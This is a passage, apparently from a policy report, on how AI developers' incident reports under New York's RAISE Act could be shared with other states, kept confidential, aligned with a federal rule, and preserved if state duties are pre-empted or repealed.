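Developers could then prepare one incident report and send it to every government by the earliest deadline. If Alder finished its report within New York's 72-hour deadline, it could send the same file to California twelve days before it was due. Each state could ask for its own extra fields later.

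The RAISE Act exempts reports from public disclosure even after DIGIT shares them with other government bodies. But that exemption applies under New York's public-records law, which doesn't bind agencies in other states, so a journalist might be able to get Alder's report from a state with weaker protection. Before DIGIT sends a report, it should check the recipient's law or get a confidentiality agreement that is enforceable under that law.

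Narayan argues for sharing anyway. Models in internal use sometimes have fewer safeguards than public products, so the earliest evidence of a serious risk may be in a confidential filing. But the risk of theft grows with each copy. If Alder and six state agencies each kept the report, and each had a 2 per cent chance of a break-in every year, the yearly chance that a thief could get it would be about 13 per cent. Officials could instead read a single copy on a shared platform.

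New York has also prepared for a federal system. DIGIT can accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's, even if the federal rule is only a guidance document. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also violates New York law. If the federal rule is later weakened or repealed so that it no longer qualifies, DIGIT must withdraw its acceptance, and developers go back to the state's rule. Other states could copy this clause to reduce duplicate filing without relying on the federal government to keep its rule.

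### What a new law or government could undo

Congress could also override, or pre-empt, the state laws. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that called for this and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order doesn't override any state law by itself. That would take further action by federal agencies or the courts. Until then, companies should assume that the New York and California rules apply.

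A federal law may have become more likely. Tam reported in *United States* in November 2026 that several bipartisan bills would require independent audits and incident reports, though none had passed. Crowell & Moring wrote the same month that the new majorities in Congress had promised to legislate on AI.

The effect on a registry would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. If federal law set a minimum standard and let states go further, New York could keep its list and its charge. If Congress created a national registry, New York could hand over its records, provided they were in a shared format. If Congress cancelled the state duties and created nothing, DIGIT would lose both its power to demand filings and its income from developers. Alder could then take down its reports, unless another law required them.

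The Act states that if a court strikes down part of it, the rest should survive, so New York could lose registration and still require developers to publish transparency reports. A registry that relied on DIGIT's list to find developers would then need another way to find them.

A new government can end a scheme faster if the scheme depends on an executive order than on a statute. President Biden's compute reporting ended when his successor revoked the order, while New York's governor would need the legislature to repeal the RAISE Act. But DIGIT could drop anything it had added through its own rules, such as a link to each developer's reports, without the legislature's approval. If the links and the archive proved useful, the legislature should write them into the Act.

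An independent group should also be able to restart the registry without the state's help. To make that possible, DIGIT should regularly release the public entries and archived reports, with permission to reuse them, while it still has the money and authority to do so. The confidential filings would have to stay with the state, and a repeal should specify who keeps them and for how long.
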